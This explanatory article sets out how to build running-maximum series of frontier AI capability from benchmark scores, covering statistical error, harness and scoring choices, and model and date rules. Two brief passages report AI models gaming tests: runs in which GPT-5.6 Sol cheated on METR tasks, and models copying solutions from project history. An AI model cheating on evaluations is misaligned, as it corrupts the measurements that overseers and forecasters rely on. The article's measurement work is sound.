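# Building a running-maximum series of AI capability from many developers' benchmark scores

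## What is a running-maximum capability series?

A running-maximum capability series tracks the best benchmark score that any AI model had reached by each date, whichever company made the model. Like the long-jump world record, it changes only when a new result beats the previous best. Researchers build such series to see how fast the most capable AI systems are improving. Forecasters extend them to estimate when an available model will first reach a given level, including levels at which it could help someone do serious harm.

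A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that people use to test and compare many models. The tasks may be multiple-choice science questions, as in GPQA Diamond, or real bugs in open-source software that the model must fix, as in SWE-bench Verified. The score is usually the percentage of tasks that the model gets right. Developers publish scores for their own models, outside testers publish others, and a benchmark hub collects them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, runs such a hub, which combines its own test results with those from official leaderboards and other primary sources.

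A score is only an estimate. Had the benchmark's makers picked other questions of the same kind, or had the model answered the same questions a second time, the percentage would have come out a little different. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from an unlimited pool of possible questions. What one would like to know is the model's average over the whole pool. Nobody can observe that average, and the published score estimates it. The standard error is the typical size of the chance gap between the two. For questions with only right and wrong answers it is

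SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. A model that solves 65.5% of the 5,000 problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. The same percentage on the 164 problems of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, would have a standard error of 3.7 points. The usual 95% range is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so in the HumanEval case it runs from about 58% to 73%.

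The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but often they are not. If several questions are about the same passage, a model that misreads it tends to get them all wrong. For DROP, a reading benchmark with questions grouped this way, Miller calculated a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the grouping, against 0.44 without. Testers can reduce the error by adding questions. They can also have the model answer each question several times, but this reduces only the error from the model's own randomness, not the error from the choice of questions. In an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, Miller shows that no number of repeats can cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by more than two-thirds.

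### The formula and the staircase

Give each counted model a number i, and write sᵢ for its score and rᵢ for its release date. "Counted" means that the model meets whatever conditions the builder of the series has set. The running maximum at date t is then

M(t) = max { sᵢ : rᵢ ≤ t }

or in words, the highest score among all counted models released by that date. M(t) can rise or stay level but cannot fall, because a new release adds a score to the set and never takes one away. On a chart it draws a staircase, flat for as long as nothing beats the current best and then jumping on the day that something does. A model that scores strictly higher than every earlier counted model when it comes out is a record; some sources call it "SOTA on release", for "state of the art".

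Suppose three developers, A, B and C, release five models in one year. A's models score 60 in January and 65 in July, B's score 66 in March and 72 in September, and C's only model scores 64 in April.

| Month | Release | Score | Running maximum | Developer A alone | Average of all models so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | A's first model | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60.0 |
| March | B's first model | 66 | 66 | 60 | 63.0 |
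| April | C's model | 64 | 66 | 60 | 63.3 |
| July | A's second model | 65 | 66 | 65 | 63.8 |
| September | B's second model | 72 | 72 | 65 | 65.4 |

The running maximum goes 60, 66, 66, 66, 72. A's January model and both of B's models set the records. A's July model scores five points higher than A's previous best but lower than a model B released four months earlier, so the running maximum stays at 66. The series for A alone rises only once, in July.

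A list from Epoch AI, with data as of 1 September 2026, shows a similar staircase for real models. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI computes from scores on 41 benchmarks. OpenAI's o1 came out on 17 December 2024 and scored 142.67. In the following weeks, DeepSeek released R1 (139.72), OpenAI released o3-mini (141.49) and GPT-4.5 (137.63), and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet (141.80). All four scored below o1, so the running maximum did not change. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it to 144.63 on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 raised it to 147.06 sixteen days later. From September 2024 to June 2026, the list has thirteen records, ten by OpenAI, two by Google DeepMind and one by Anthropic. The last is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 162.48. Two models released in July 2026 came close to that score but did not pass it.

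The flat steps vary greatly in length. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the highest ECI score for roughly a year after March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and o1 had the second-longest run, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of top model since February 2024, with a median time at the top of about seven weeks. That count treats each model separately, so it includes the change from OpenAI's o3 to o3-pro.

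Most models never set a record, so they don't appear in the running-maximum series. In a separate analysis of 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025, Epoch AI found 17 that set a record. A trend fitted to those 17 points uses only about a ninth of the models, so an error in a record-setting model's score matters far more than an error in another model's score.

A list of record-setting models needs a rule for models released on the same day. OpenAI released o4-mini on the same day as o3, and o4-mini's score of 146.40 also beat every earlier score, but Epoch AI's list of records includes only o3. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, use a looser rule, under which a model is on the frontier if no model with an earlier date has a higher score. This rule would include both models, as well as any model that ties the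 existing record. M(t) is the same under either rule. The choice matters only when someone fits a line through the individual models, because the looser rule adds points, some of which lie below M(t).

### Why take the maximum over all developers?

The frontier is the best capability among the counted models at a given date. Earlier work had forecast average performance, but Pimpale and colleagues forecast the frontier because the best model determines which tasks people can automate at a given time. The best models are also the most likely source of new risks.

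Suppose a score of 65 in the table marks the point at which a model gives real help with some dangerous task. The running maximum passes 65 in March, when developer B releases its first model. Someone who watched only developer A would put the date in July. The average reaches 65 in September, six months after the capability became available, and by then the best model scores 72.

Averages are also unsuitable here because they can fall when no capability has been lost. In September 2024, six days after OpenAI's o1-mini set a record of 136.64 on the ECI, Alibaba's Qwen team released a set of small programming models, including one that scores 87.28. Including that model lowers the average, even though people could still use o1-mini. An average over all releases depends partly on how many small models developers publish, which has little to do with when a capability first exists.

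A series built from a single developer's models reaches any given level on the same day as the full series or later. Those models are a subset of the counted models, so on the same scores their maximum can't exceed M(t). How much later the series reaches a level depends on how often that developer holds the lead. A single-developer series is suited to questions about that developer, such as when its own models will need stronger safeguards. Estimating when a capability will exist anywhere requires the maximum over every developer whose models could have it.

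### The true frontier and the observed one

What a forecaster wants to know is how capable the best model really is. Write μᵢ for the true level of model i, meaning the average it would get over the whole pool of possible questions if somebody tested it properly. The true frontier is

F(t) = max { μᵢ : rᵢ ≤ t }

and M(t), built from published scores, is an estimate of it. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Accounting for multiplicity in machine learning benchmark performance*, draw the same distinction for "state of the art" in machine learning generally. They point out that researchers seldom describe the highest reported score as an estimate, although it is one. Miller likewise notes that the custom in the field is to print the top score in bold, without necessarily testing whether its lead is larger than chance would produce.

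The distinction matters even for well-known records. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's year at the top of the ECI with a score of 126.51 against 126.19. Epoch AI's 90% intervals are 122.14 to 128.87 for Claude 3 Opus and 120.78 to 130.06 for GPT-4. Under the rule for M(t), this was a record, so the staircase has a step there. But the intervals overlap so much that we can't tell from the two scores whether the true frontier moved that day.

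If B's March model in the small example had a lucky run, and its true level is 63 rather than 66 while the other four scores are exactly right, the true frontier is 60, 63, 64, 65, 72. The running maximum is still 60, 66, 66, 66, 72. C's April model and A's July model were real advances, but they don't appear in the running maximum. The level of 65 also appears to be reached in March, although no model reached it until July. Because M(t) cannot fall, the inflated 66 stays until some model scores higher.

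Chance error of this kind pushes the running maximum up on average, even when individual scores are as likely to be too low as too high. This happens because a model with a lucky score is more likely to come out highest. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Møllersen and Holsbø illustrate it with 1,000 programs that each guess the outcome of 20 coin flips. Each program's true success rate is 50%, but there is an 18% chance that at least one gets 18 or more right. Benchmark scores for leading models are much less noisy than that, and the size of the bias depends on how many models are close to the top and how large their standard errors are.

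Missing test results, by contrast, can make M(t) too low. A counted model that nobody has tested has no sᵢ, so it cannot raise M(t) however capable it is. Epoch AI requires results on at least four benchmarks before it gives a model an ECI score, so a strong new model with results on only three is absent from the series until somebody tests it on a fourth.

Poorly run tests can also lower the running maximum. A model's score depends on the harness, meaning the software, tools, prompts and limits with which testers run it. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a deliberately simple harness, when the best public harness known to use the same model had reached 62.2%. Epoch AI's scoring of GPQA Diamond gives no credit for answers outside the required format, so it recorded 15% for Yi-34B-Chat, although blind guessing earns 25%. This did not affect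 the series, because Yi-34B-Chat was far from the frontier. But a similar loss in a model that would otherwise have set a record removes a step from the series or makes it lower than it should be.

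## Where do the scores come from, and when can they go into one series?

The scores in a running-maximum series come from the hubs' own tests, from leaderboards and from developers' reports. Two scores belong in one series only if the testers used the same version of the benchmark and ran the models in comparable ways. Testers often don't do this, and the resulting difference in scores can be larger than the gap between one record and the next.

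### The main hubs in late 2026

Besides Epoch AI, four organisations publish scores useful for such a series. Artificial Analysis, an analytics firm, tests models on a set of benchmarks and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. Arena is a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which models wrote them. The ARC Prize Foundation makes ARC-AGI, a family of puzzle and game benchmarks. METR, a research organisation, measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own.

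| Hub | Who runs the tests | Which models | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Its own staff for some benchmarks, leaderboard maintainers and developers for the rest | Leading releases from the main developers first, then the best downloadable models and others of research interest | Scores, standard errors, links to sources and logs of most of its own runs |
| Artificial Analysis | Its own staff | Commercial and downloadable models from many developers | The index, the scores behind it and the method |
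| Arena | Members of the public, by voting | Models that developers make available for comparison | Ratings and rankings |
| ARC Prize | The foundation's staff, for the results it marks as verified | A selection of leading models | ARC-AGI scores and the cost per task |
| METR | Its own staff | A selection of leading models | Time horizons, with ranges of uncertainty |

These numbers are not interchangeable. An Arena rating reflects how often people prefer a model's answers to those of other models, so it has no fixed maximum and isn't based on a percentage. Epoch AI leaves such ratings out of the ECI because its method needs scores between 0 and 1. METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, where a task's length is METR's estimate of how long skilled people need to complete it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026,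 METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

An index can also hide how much evidence is behind each of its components. In Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions and another component has only 40, but each counts for 10% of the index. For a model that gets half the answers right, the standard error from a single pass would be about 1.6 percentage points on 1,000 questions and 7.9 on 40. Each model attempts the 40 questions five times, which removes only part of the larger error.

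Papers With Code, an older hub, collected results that researchers had reported in machine-learning papers. Meta, which owned the site, closed it in 2025, so it is useful for a benchmark's history but not for recent records.

### Who ran the test

A score published by a hub may come from a test that someone else ran. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 benchmarks used to calculate the ECI, which currently has scores for 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes the scores for 32 from external leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for the other 14. The total of 41 in the previous section probably comes from an earlier version of the list, since Epoch AI has been adding benchmarks quickly. The 59 include the old and corrected versions of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, as separate entries.

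Most of the 14 benchmarks with developer-reported scores are old ones such as MMLU and GSM8K, which Epoch AI added to get a wider range of difficulty. They help place early models on the scale but are of little use for identifying the record holder in 2026. The 32 external benchmarks need more care, because "external" does not always mean an independent tester ran the model. Some leaderboards accept results that others submit, and Epoch AI relies on the maintainers to check them. One of the 32, GDPval, is OpenAI's own benchmark.

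Epoch AI checked published scores on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, against its own runs for eight models, each from a different developer. None of the eight gaps was larger than chance would explain. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. The published score exceeded Epoch AI's by the most for Llama 4 Maverick, where Meta reported 69.8% and Epoch AI measured 67%. For Mistral Large, the published score came from a third party and was 2.7 points lower than Epoch AI's.

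That is reassuring, but the test could catch only large exaggerations. Epoch AI's standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so a developer could have overstated a score by four points without failing it. In an earlier case, Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings, but it could not tell which ones because those who publish scores often leave out the prompt and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are). Developers can also choose which results to publish, and comparing published scores won't reveal this.

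### One model, several scores

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra had scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day. The benchmark consists of games whose rules the player has to work out. The 62.7% came from the foundation's Standard harness, which treats every developer's models alike. The 99.9% came from its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing context, the record of earlier steps that the model can still read during a game. ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models.

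If a series used the 99.9% and another developer's model later scored 80% with the Standard harness, the series would stay flat, even though the new model had beaten Astra by 17 points under the same conditions. The 99.9% is still useful to anyone asking whether a capability exists yet, because it is closer to what people can get out of Astra with good software.

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes the same trade-off for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. A standard harness is usually enough for comparing models, but assessing the frontier requires the best available products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Tuning the harness to each model makes the comparison less fair and can raise scores on that one benchmark without making the model more useful. A forecaster can keep two series, one with a fixed harness to measure the rate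 of progress and one with the best harness for each model to estimate the level reached. Switching between these approaches within a series would create a jump unrelated to the models.

Scoring rules can matter as much as the software. METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores the runs in which the model cheated. Counting these runs as failures lowers the horizon, and counting them as successes raises it. If the previous best were 20 hours, only the two larger figures would set a record. METR doesn't consider the figures robust, and it calls its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, which the two larger figures far exceed.

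Most differences between harnesses are smaller than these, though still large enough to determine whether a score sets a record. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold (the part of the harness that gives an agent its tools and runs it step by step) moved GPT-5's result by up to 11% and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Simple question-and-answer tests are less sensitive to the setup. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so the standard error at that level is about 3 points, and chance could account for the spread.

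Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem in text before it answers. More effort usually costs more and often raises the score, so "o3" without an effort level doesn't fully describe what was tested. Even when a tester chooses a level, the setting may not reach the model. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss through several hosting companies, and in one case the effort setting was lost between the service relaying the requests and Amazon's hosting platform, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

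Other hosts cut answers short or returned errors, and Epoch AI counted any request that still failed after several tries as a wrong answer in its experiment. Hosts were also noticeably worse at serving a recent model than an established one. This especially affects a running maximum, because only new releases can set records and testers want to score them straight away. An independent score from a model's first week may therefore be too low. Epoch AI normally clears such errors before it reports a score on its public hub.

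A further choice is how many attempts the model gets and what the tester does with them. The usual measure, pass@1, is the average success rate of single attempts. Taking more attempts and averaging them makes pass@1 more precise but does not push it up. Counting a question as solved if any of k attempts succeeds gives pass@k, which can be far higher. If a model has the same chance p of solving each question and its attempts are independent, then

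pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

How much a model gains from extra tries depends on how its successes are spread across questions. If it has an independent 30% chance of solving each question on every try, it would score 30% on average with one try and 83% with five. But the score would stay at 30% with any number of tries if the model always solves the same three questions in ten and never solves the others.

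For a best-of-k score, a program or another model picks one of the k attempts as the final answer. It has to choose without access to the correct answer, so the score is usually lower than pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts is correct. Majority voting is a related method that uses the model's most frequent answer.

Developers change these choices between releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* notes that OpenAI cut the number of attempts in its majority voting on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 64 to 8 between o1 and o3. Anthropic switched between averages of 5 and 10 trials on GPQA. In the table of SWE-bench Verified scores in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, only the scores for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are comparable with each other. A running maximum built from that table would reflect differences in test methods as well as in models.

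For the ECI, Epoch AI keeps a model's highest score on each benchmark when it has results for several effort levels or hosts. It combines results only when the model name and release date match, so versions of GPT-4o from different days remain separate. Using the highest scores suits an estimate of the frontier, but a model's index value may then mix high effort on one benchmark with medium effort on another, and so not reflect any single setting. Choosing the highest of several runs also includes some that scored well by chance.

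### When the benchmark changes

Even with a fixed harness, a benchmark's questions and answers can change. FrontierMath has several hundred very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. In a notice dated 11 May 2026 on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The total was higher after people checked them. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI fixed 135 problems and removed 12 in the corrected version of 12 June, which together make up 42% of the original 350. The new version has 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4.

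The correction raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's posts. Joining the old and corrected scores in one series can still produce a false record. Suppose 40% of the old problems had wrong reference answers, and a model scored 30% on the old version. If it got no credit on the faulty problems, it solved half of the sound ones. Suppose it would also score 50% on the corrected version, where a newer model scores 48%. The joined series would show the newer model beating the record by 18 points, although the older model would do better on the same problems.

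Dividing the old score by the share of sound problems, as in this example, gives a rough correction. It assumes that the faulty problems were as hard as the others and that no model ever matched a wrong reference answer. Only running the same models on both versions can test these assumptions. It is best to re-run the old record holders and the models just behind them first, because a correction can change their order. Including some weaker models also helps, since the correction may add more points at one level of ability than at another.

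Epoch AI includes both versions in the ECI as separate benchmarks. It rescales the old scores for the known error rate and drops a model's old score if the model also has a new one. No model therefore has scores on both versions in the calculation, so the two are linked only through models' scores on other benchmarks. A series based on FrontierMath alone doesn't have those other scores, so it needs models that were run on both versions.

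SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, but Epoch AI uses only 484 because the other 16 don't run reliably on its systems. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its harness and token limits, and scores improved significantly. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that it re-ran key models and that its standard chart now shows only results from the new setup. Without the re-runs, the higher scores would have looked like a sudden advance in programming ability.

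Some of the problems were also faulty. Eleven days after that upgrade, OpenAI, which had released the benchmark in 2024, announced that it would stop using it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of 138 audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit covered problems that models often failed, so that share can't be applied to the whole benchmark. Still, it comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, which is more than the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

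Other faults push scores up. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems during training. In addition, some solutions pass the automatic tests but aren't good enough to use. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of the software projects reviewed passing solutions and judged many unfit to be added to the project. Their projects account for 95 of the 500 problems. METR took the solutions from Epoch AI's existing runs, which is possible only when a tester keeps the models' full output as well as the scores.

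Moving to a newer benchmark doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew its support after finding about 30% of the tasks faulty. Artificial Analysis had already replaced it with DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index in June 2026, because some models had copied the solution from a project's history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that, with this change, the score of OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76, passing Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73. A forecaster who copied the index in May and again in July would have recorded 11 points of progress, even though the model had not changed.

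### A procedure for recording scores

Give each score its own row, even when one model has several. The example below uses Epoch AI's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and exact version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version |
| Release date | 22 October 2024 |
| Benchmark, version and number of questions | GPQA Diamond, 198 questions |
| Who ran the test | Epoch AI |
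| Harness and prompt | The Inspect testing software, with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning and no worked examples |
| Settings | Default temperature |
| Attempts and how the tester combined them | 16 runs, averaged |
| Score and uncertainty | 55%, plus or minus 3 points |
| Source and date of retrieval | Link to the log, with the day of download |

For newer models, the record should also include the reasoning effort, the token limit and the company that hosted the model. All records should include any questions the tester left out and how the tester marked runs with cheating or technical errors. Unknown fields should be marked "unknown" instead of being filled in with the usual setting.

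When a model has more than one score for the same benchmark version, choose in this order:

1. a score from an independent tester that ran the leading models itself, all with the same harness;
2. a score from the benchmark's official leaderboard, if its maintainers ran the model or checked the result;
3. the developer's own score, if the developer describes the harness, the settings and the number of attempts;
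4. the developer's score without those details, marked as provisional.

Fixing the order of preference before looking at the scores makes it less tempting to pick the highest number or whichever fits the expected trend. If a developer's score is more than two standard errors above the independent one, it is worth checking the independent test for a technical fault before accepting either. Keeping the rejected score lets you draw the series both ways and see whether any record depends on the choice.

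New results can change the ECI values of old models that nobody has tested again, because Epoch AI fits the index to all its data at once. An older Epoch AI page, *o1 (high)*, gives that model an index value of 141, while the list from September 2026 has a single entry for o1 at 142.67. Epoch AI's *AI Benchmarking Hub* (2024) offers the data as a download and includes the date of access in its suggested citation. Anyone building a series should keep every file they download and put its access date on each chart made from it.

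## Which models count, and from what date?

Calculating the running maximum requires a list of models and a date for each one, and the right choices depend on the question. Models that only a few companies can use should count if the question is when a capability will first exist, but not if it is when the public will have it.

### Public release, limited access and internal use

A developer can offer a model to anyone, restrict it to chosen partners or keep it for its own staff. The simplest rule is to count only generally available models. Outsiders can test these models, so a false or inflated score is easier to catch. But the rule dates a capability to the model's launch, which may be months after the developer first had the model working.

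Counting restricted models brings the recorded date closer to when the capability first existed. Restricted models can also affect people who have no access to them. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, a limited-access programme, used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software bugs before any public release. Epoch AI reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. The timing suggests a link but doesn't prove one.

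Counting internal models would give the earliest dates, but outsiders seldom have comparable scores for them. A series that includes an internal model whenever its developer publishes a result partly measures how open each developer is.

A series can also shift from tracking research results to tracking product launches. In Epoch AI's analysis of 149 models, the first three of the 17 records are DeepMind's Gopher, Google's GLaM, and Megatron-Turing NLG from Microsoft and Nvidia. Epoch AI labels all three "Unreleased". A rule requiring public access would start the series with OpenAI's InstructGPT, at 104.57 in January 2022, when GLaM had already scored 109.02. Both versions include GPT-3.5 as a record that March, and all later records are products that outsiders could use.

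### Claude Mythos Preview in two series

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to a few major technology companies, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that a main reason for avoiding a general release was the model's ability to turn software flaws into working attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model and describes it in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* as a step up over earlier frontier models.

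METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers "public" models, but on 8 May METR added "Claude Mythos Preview (early)", with an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released generally in February, was about 12 hours. Leaving out Mythos Preview would remove this increase from METR's series, but the series still wouldn't be a reliable record of public models, because METR had no time horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, both released in April. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

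Epoch AI's ECI table of 1 September 2026 has no entry for Mythos Preview. Its spring records are GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March (158.55), GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April (161.71) and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June (162.48). The series is flat between 5 March and 23 April, and we can't tell from this table whether Mythos Preview would have changed that.

| Supposed ECI of Mythos Preview | Records from March to June 2026 |
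|---|---|
| None, as in the actual table | GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5 |
| 160 | GPT-5.4 Pro, Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5 |
| 162 | GPT-5.4 Pro, Mythos Preview, Claude Fable 5 |
| 163 | GPT-5.4 Pro, Mythos Preview |

With a score of 163, the series would have passed 162 on 7 April, nine weeks earlier than it does in the table.

Mythos Preview is probably missing because it had too few results on the right benchmarks, not because restricted models are banned. Epoch AI has given ECI scores to unreleased models before. It gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks to place Mythos Preview on a separate Cyber ECI, but a model can have a Cyber ECI without qualifying for the general index. Anthropic published an ECI analysis in its model card, but the blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Mythos #3* that Anthropic used its own modified version (a fork) of the index. A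 score from a fork belongs in Epoch AI's series only if the two versions agree on the models they share.

### How many results a model needs

Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results per model to keep scores stable and fair, because a model with only two might happen to be good at those two tests. For indices that cover a single field, such as mathematics, it requires only two results in that field.

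In its analysis of 149 models, Epoch AI required only three results each for models from before 2023, when scores were scarcer. This made little difference to the frontier, because every model estimated to be on it had at least four. Refitting the index with the extra data also barely changed the rankings. The largest move was Claude 3 Haiku's, from 97th to 102nd.

A score based on four results can still be imprecise. Megatron-Turing NLG, one of the early records, has a 90% interval from 93.94 to 127.20, which runs from below the score of Meta's small LLaMA-13B to above GPT-4's.

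The minimum also tends to exclude new and restricted models, which have had the least testing. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 24 April 2026, but it has no ECI in a table that Epoch AI used for an analysis running to 28 May. The September table dates it to April with a score of 149.24, which was too low for a record. A stronger model in the same position would have changed the April part of the series retroactively, so the last few months of any series are provisional. It helps to list, next to the chart, the recent models that fall short of the minimum and any results they have.

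### Variants and same-day releases

Developers often sell several versions of a model at once. Counting every version gives the best estimate of what people can do with AI at any price. If the series includes only the main version, it stays closer to what most customers use, and developers don't get extra chances at a lucky record by releasing more versions.

Five of the thirteen ECI records since September 2024 belong to OpenAI's higher-priced "Pro" versions, from o3-pro to GPT-5.5 Pro. Without them, the September table has eleven records, because the ordinary GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 replace their Pro versions, while o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro have no replacement. Removing the five models also lowers the series from 161.71 to 158.67 on 23 April 2026 and delays its passing 160 from April to June.

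A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is the main version. Removing every model called "Pro" would also remove Gemini 3 Pro, which was Google's flagship. The smaller version isn't always weaker either, since o1-mini scores 136.64 and o1-preview scores 135.77.

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on the same day, and both beat every earlier score. The same happened in December 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro held the record at 153.06 and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 (153.31) and GPT-5.2 Pro (155.07) together. In both cases, Epoch AI counts only the higher score. Counting every model that beat all scores from earlier days adds o1-preview, o4-mini, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which raises the total from 13 to 18 models and OpenAI's count from 10 to 15.

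Counting from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the September table has 17 records under the one-a-day rule, the same as the number of lead changes The Decoder reported. The looser rule gives 22. The one-a-day rule is better for measuring how long leads last, because a model that is overtaken within hours was never really in the lead.

Builders also have to decide which versions of a model share an entry. In an earlier table, Epoch AI filed a GPT-5.2 Pro result under GPT-5.2, which can credit the ordinary model with the Pro version's performance. Combining versions from different months is worse, because it can attach a later score to an earlier date. The analysis of 149 models has one entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated 24 May 2024, with a score of 132.32. The September table has two entries, with scores of 127.17 for the May 2024 version and 132.69 for the September 2024 version.

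The combined entry therefore has a May date but a score close to the September version's. In the older analysis it sets a record, which prevents Claude 3.5 Sonnet from setting one in June with 130.00. The series there passes 132 on 24 May, nearly four months earlier than in the newer table, where it passes that level with o1-mini. Giving each version its own entry and release date avoids this problem.

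### Announcement, release and evaluation dates

Even a single version can have several dates. Epoch AI has dated the first Gemini 2.5 Pro to 25 March, 31 March and 9 April 2025 in its tables. Since o3 took the record on 16 April, Gemini 2.5 Pro held first place for 22, 16 or 7 days, depending on which date is used. The choice hardly affects a trend over several years, but it greatly affects a statistic such as the median time at the top.

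Announcements can come much earlier than releases. Epoch AI's data has separate columns for publication date and release date, which for o3 are 20 December 2024 and 16 April 2025. With publication dates, o3 would have taken the record from o1 after 15 days, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would never have held it. Publication dates are better for estimating when OpenAI first had a model of that strength, provided that the model it announced was as good as the one it later released. The score doesn't show whether it was, because it comes from the April version. Using publication dates also rewards companies for announcing early.

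A model's listed publication date may be the date for its whole family. For example, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o is listed under 13 May 2024, when the first GPT-4o came out. Using the publication date column without checking it would repeat the Gemini 1.5 Pro mistake.

The evaluation date is when a tester produced or published the score. METR says one evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and the delay before publication can be much longer. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and METR added it 77 days later, on 3 February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out two weeks before GPT-5.4, but METR added it five days after GPT-5.4, so a series built on evaluation dates would put the two models in the wrong order.

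Release dates are the best default for measuring progress, since they don't depend on how quickly testers evaluated each model. Checking old forecasts fairly also requires evaluation dates. Someone forecasting METR's series on 1 January 2026 could not have used METR's result for Gemini 3 Pro, even though the model was already out. A restricted model needs at least two dates, one for when outside users first got access and another for its general release, if there is one.

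### When a developer withdraws a model

Developers retire old models and sometimes suspend new ones. Neither changes the date on which a model first reached a given level, so M(t) does not fall when a model is withdrawn. The developer also still knows how to build the model, and other companies may soon match it.

A different series is needed for the best model that people can use today. If eᵢ is the date on which access to model i ends, this available-now maximum is

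A(t) = max { sᵢ : rᵢ ≤ t < eᵢ }

with eᵢ set to infinity for a model that never goes away. A(t) can fall. It is never higher than M(t), as long as both use the same scores and the same rule for which models count.

While Claude Fable 5 is suspended, A(t) drops by 0.77 points to the score of GPT-5.5 Pro, the next-best model in the September table, if that model is still available, but M(t) doesn't change. When access to Claude Fable 5 returns, A(t) rises again without setting a new record. The data should therefore list each period when people could use a suspended model, because a single end date can't show that access returned.

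GPT-6.1 Astra differs because it was never released to customers. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) describes how OpenAI dropped its plan to release the model that October. The model doesn't belong in a series of public models, under either M(t) or A(t), even at its planned release date. It could count in a series that includes internal models, but only if its score is comparable to the others.

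### All models and open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer can't take back downloaded copies, users can remove the safety training, and no company can monitor how they use the model. For questions about misuse, the date when open-weight models reach a capability level can therefore matter more than the date when the first model of any kind does.

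The two series come from the same table with one extra filter. These are the leaders at the start and end of the period that Epoch AI analysed, with its scores from that analysis:

| Series | 1 January 2026 | 28 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All models | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.19 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.35 |
| Open-weight models only | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.46 | Kimi K2.6, 151.60 |
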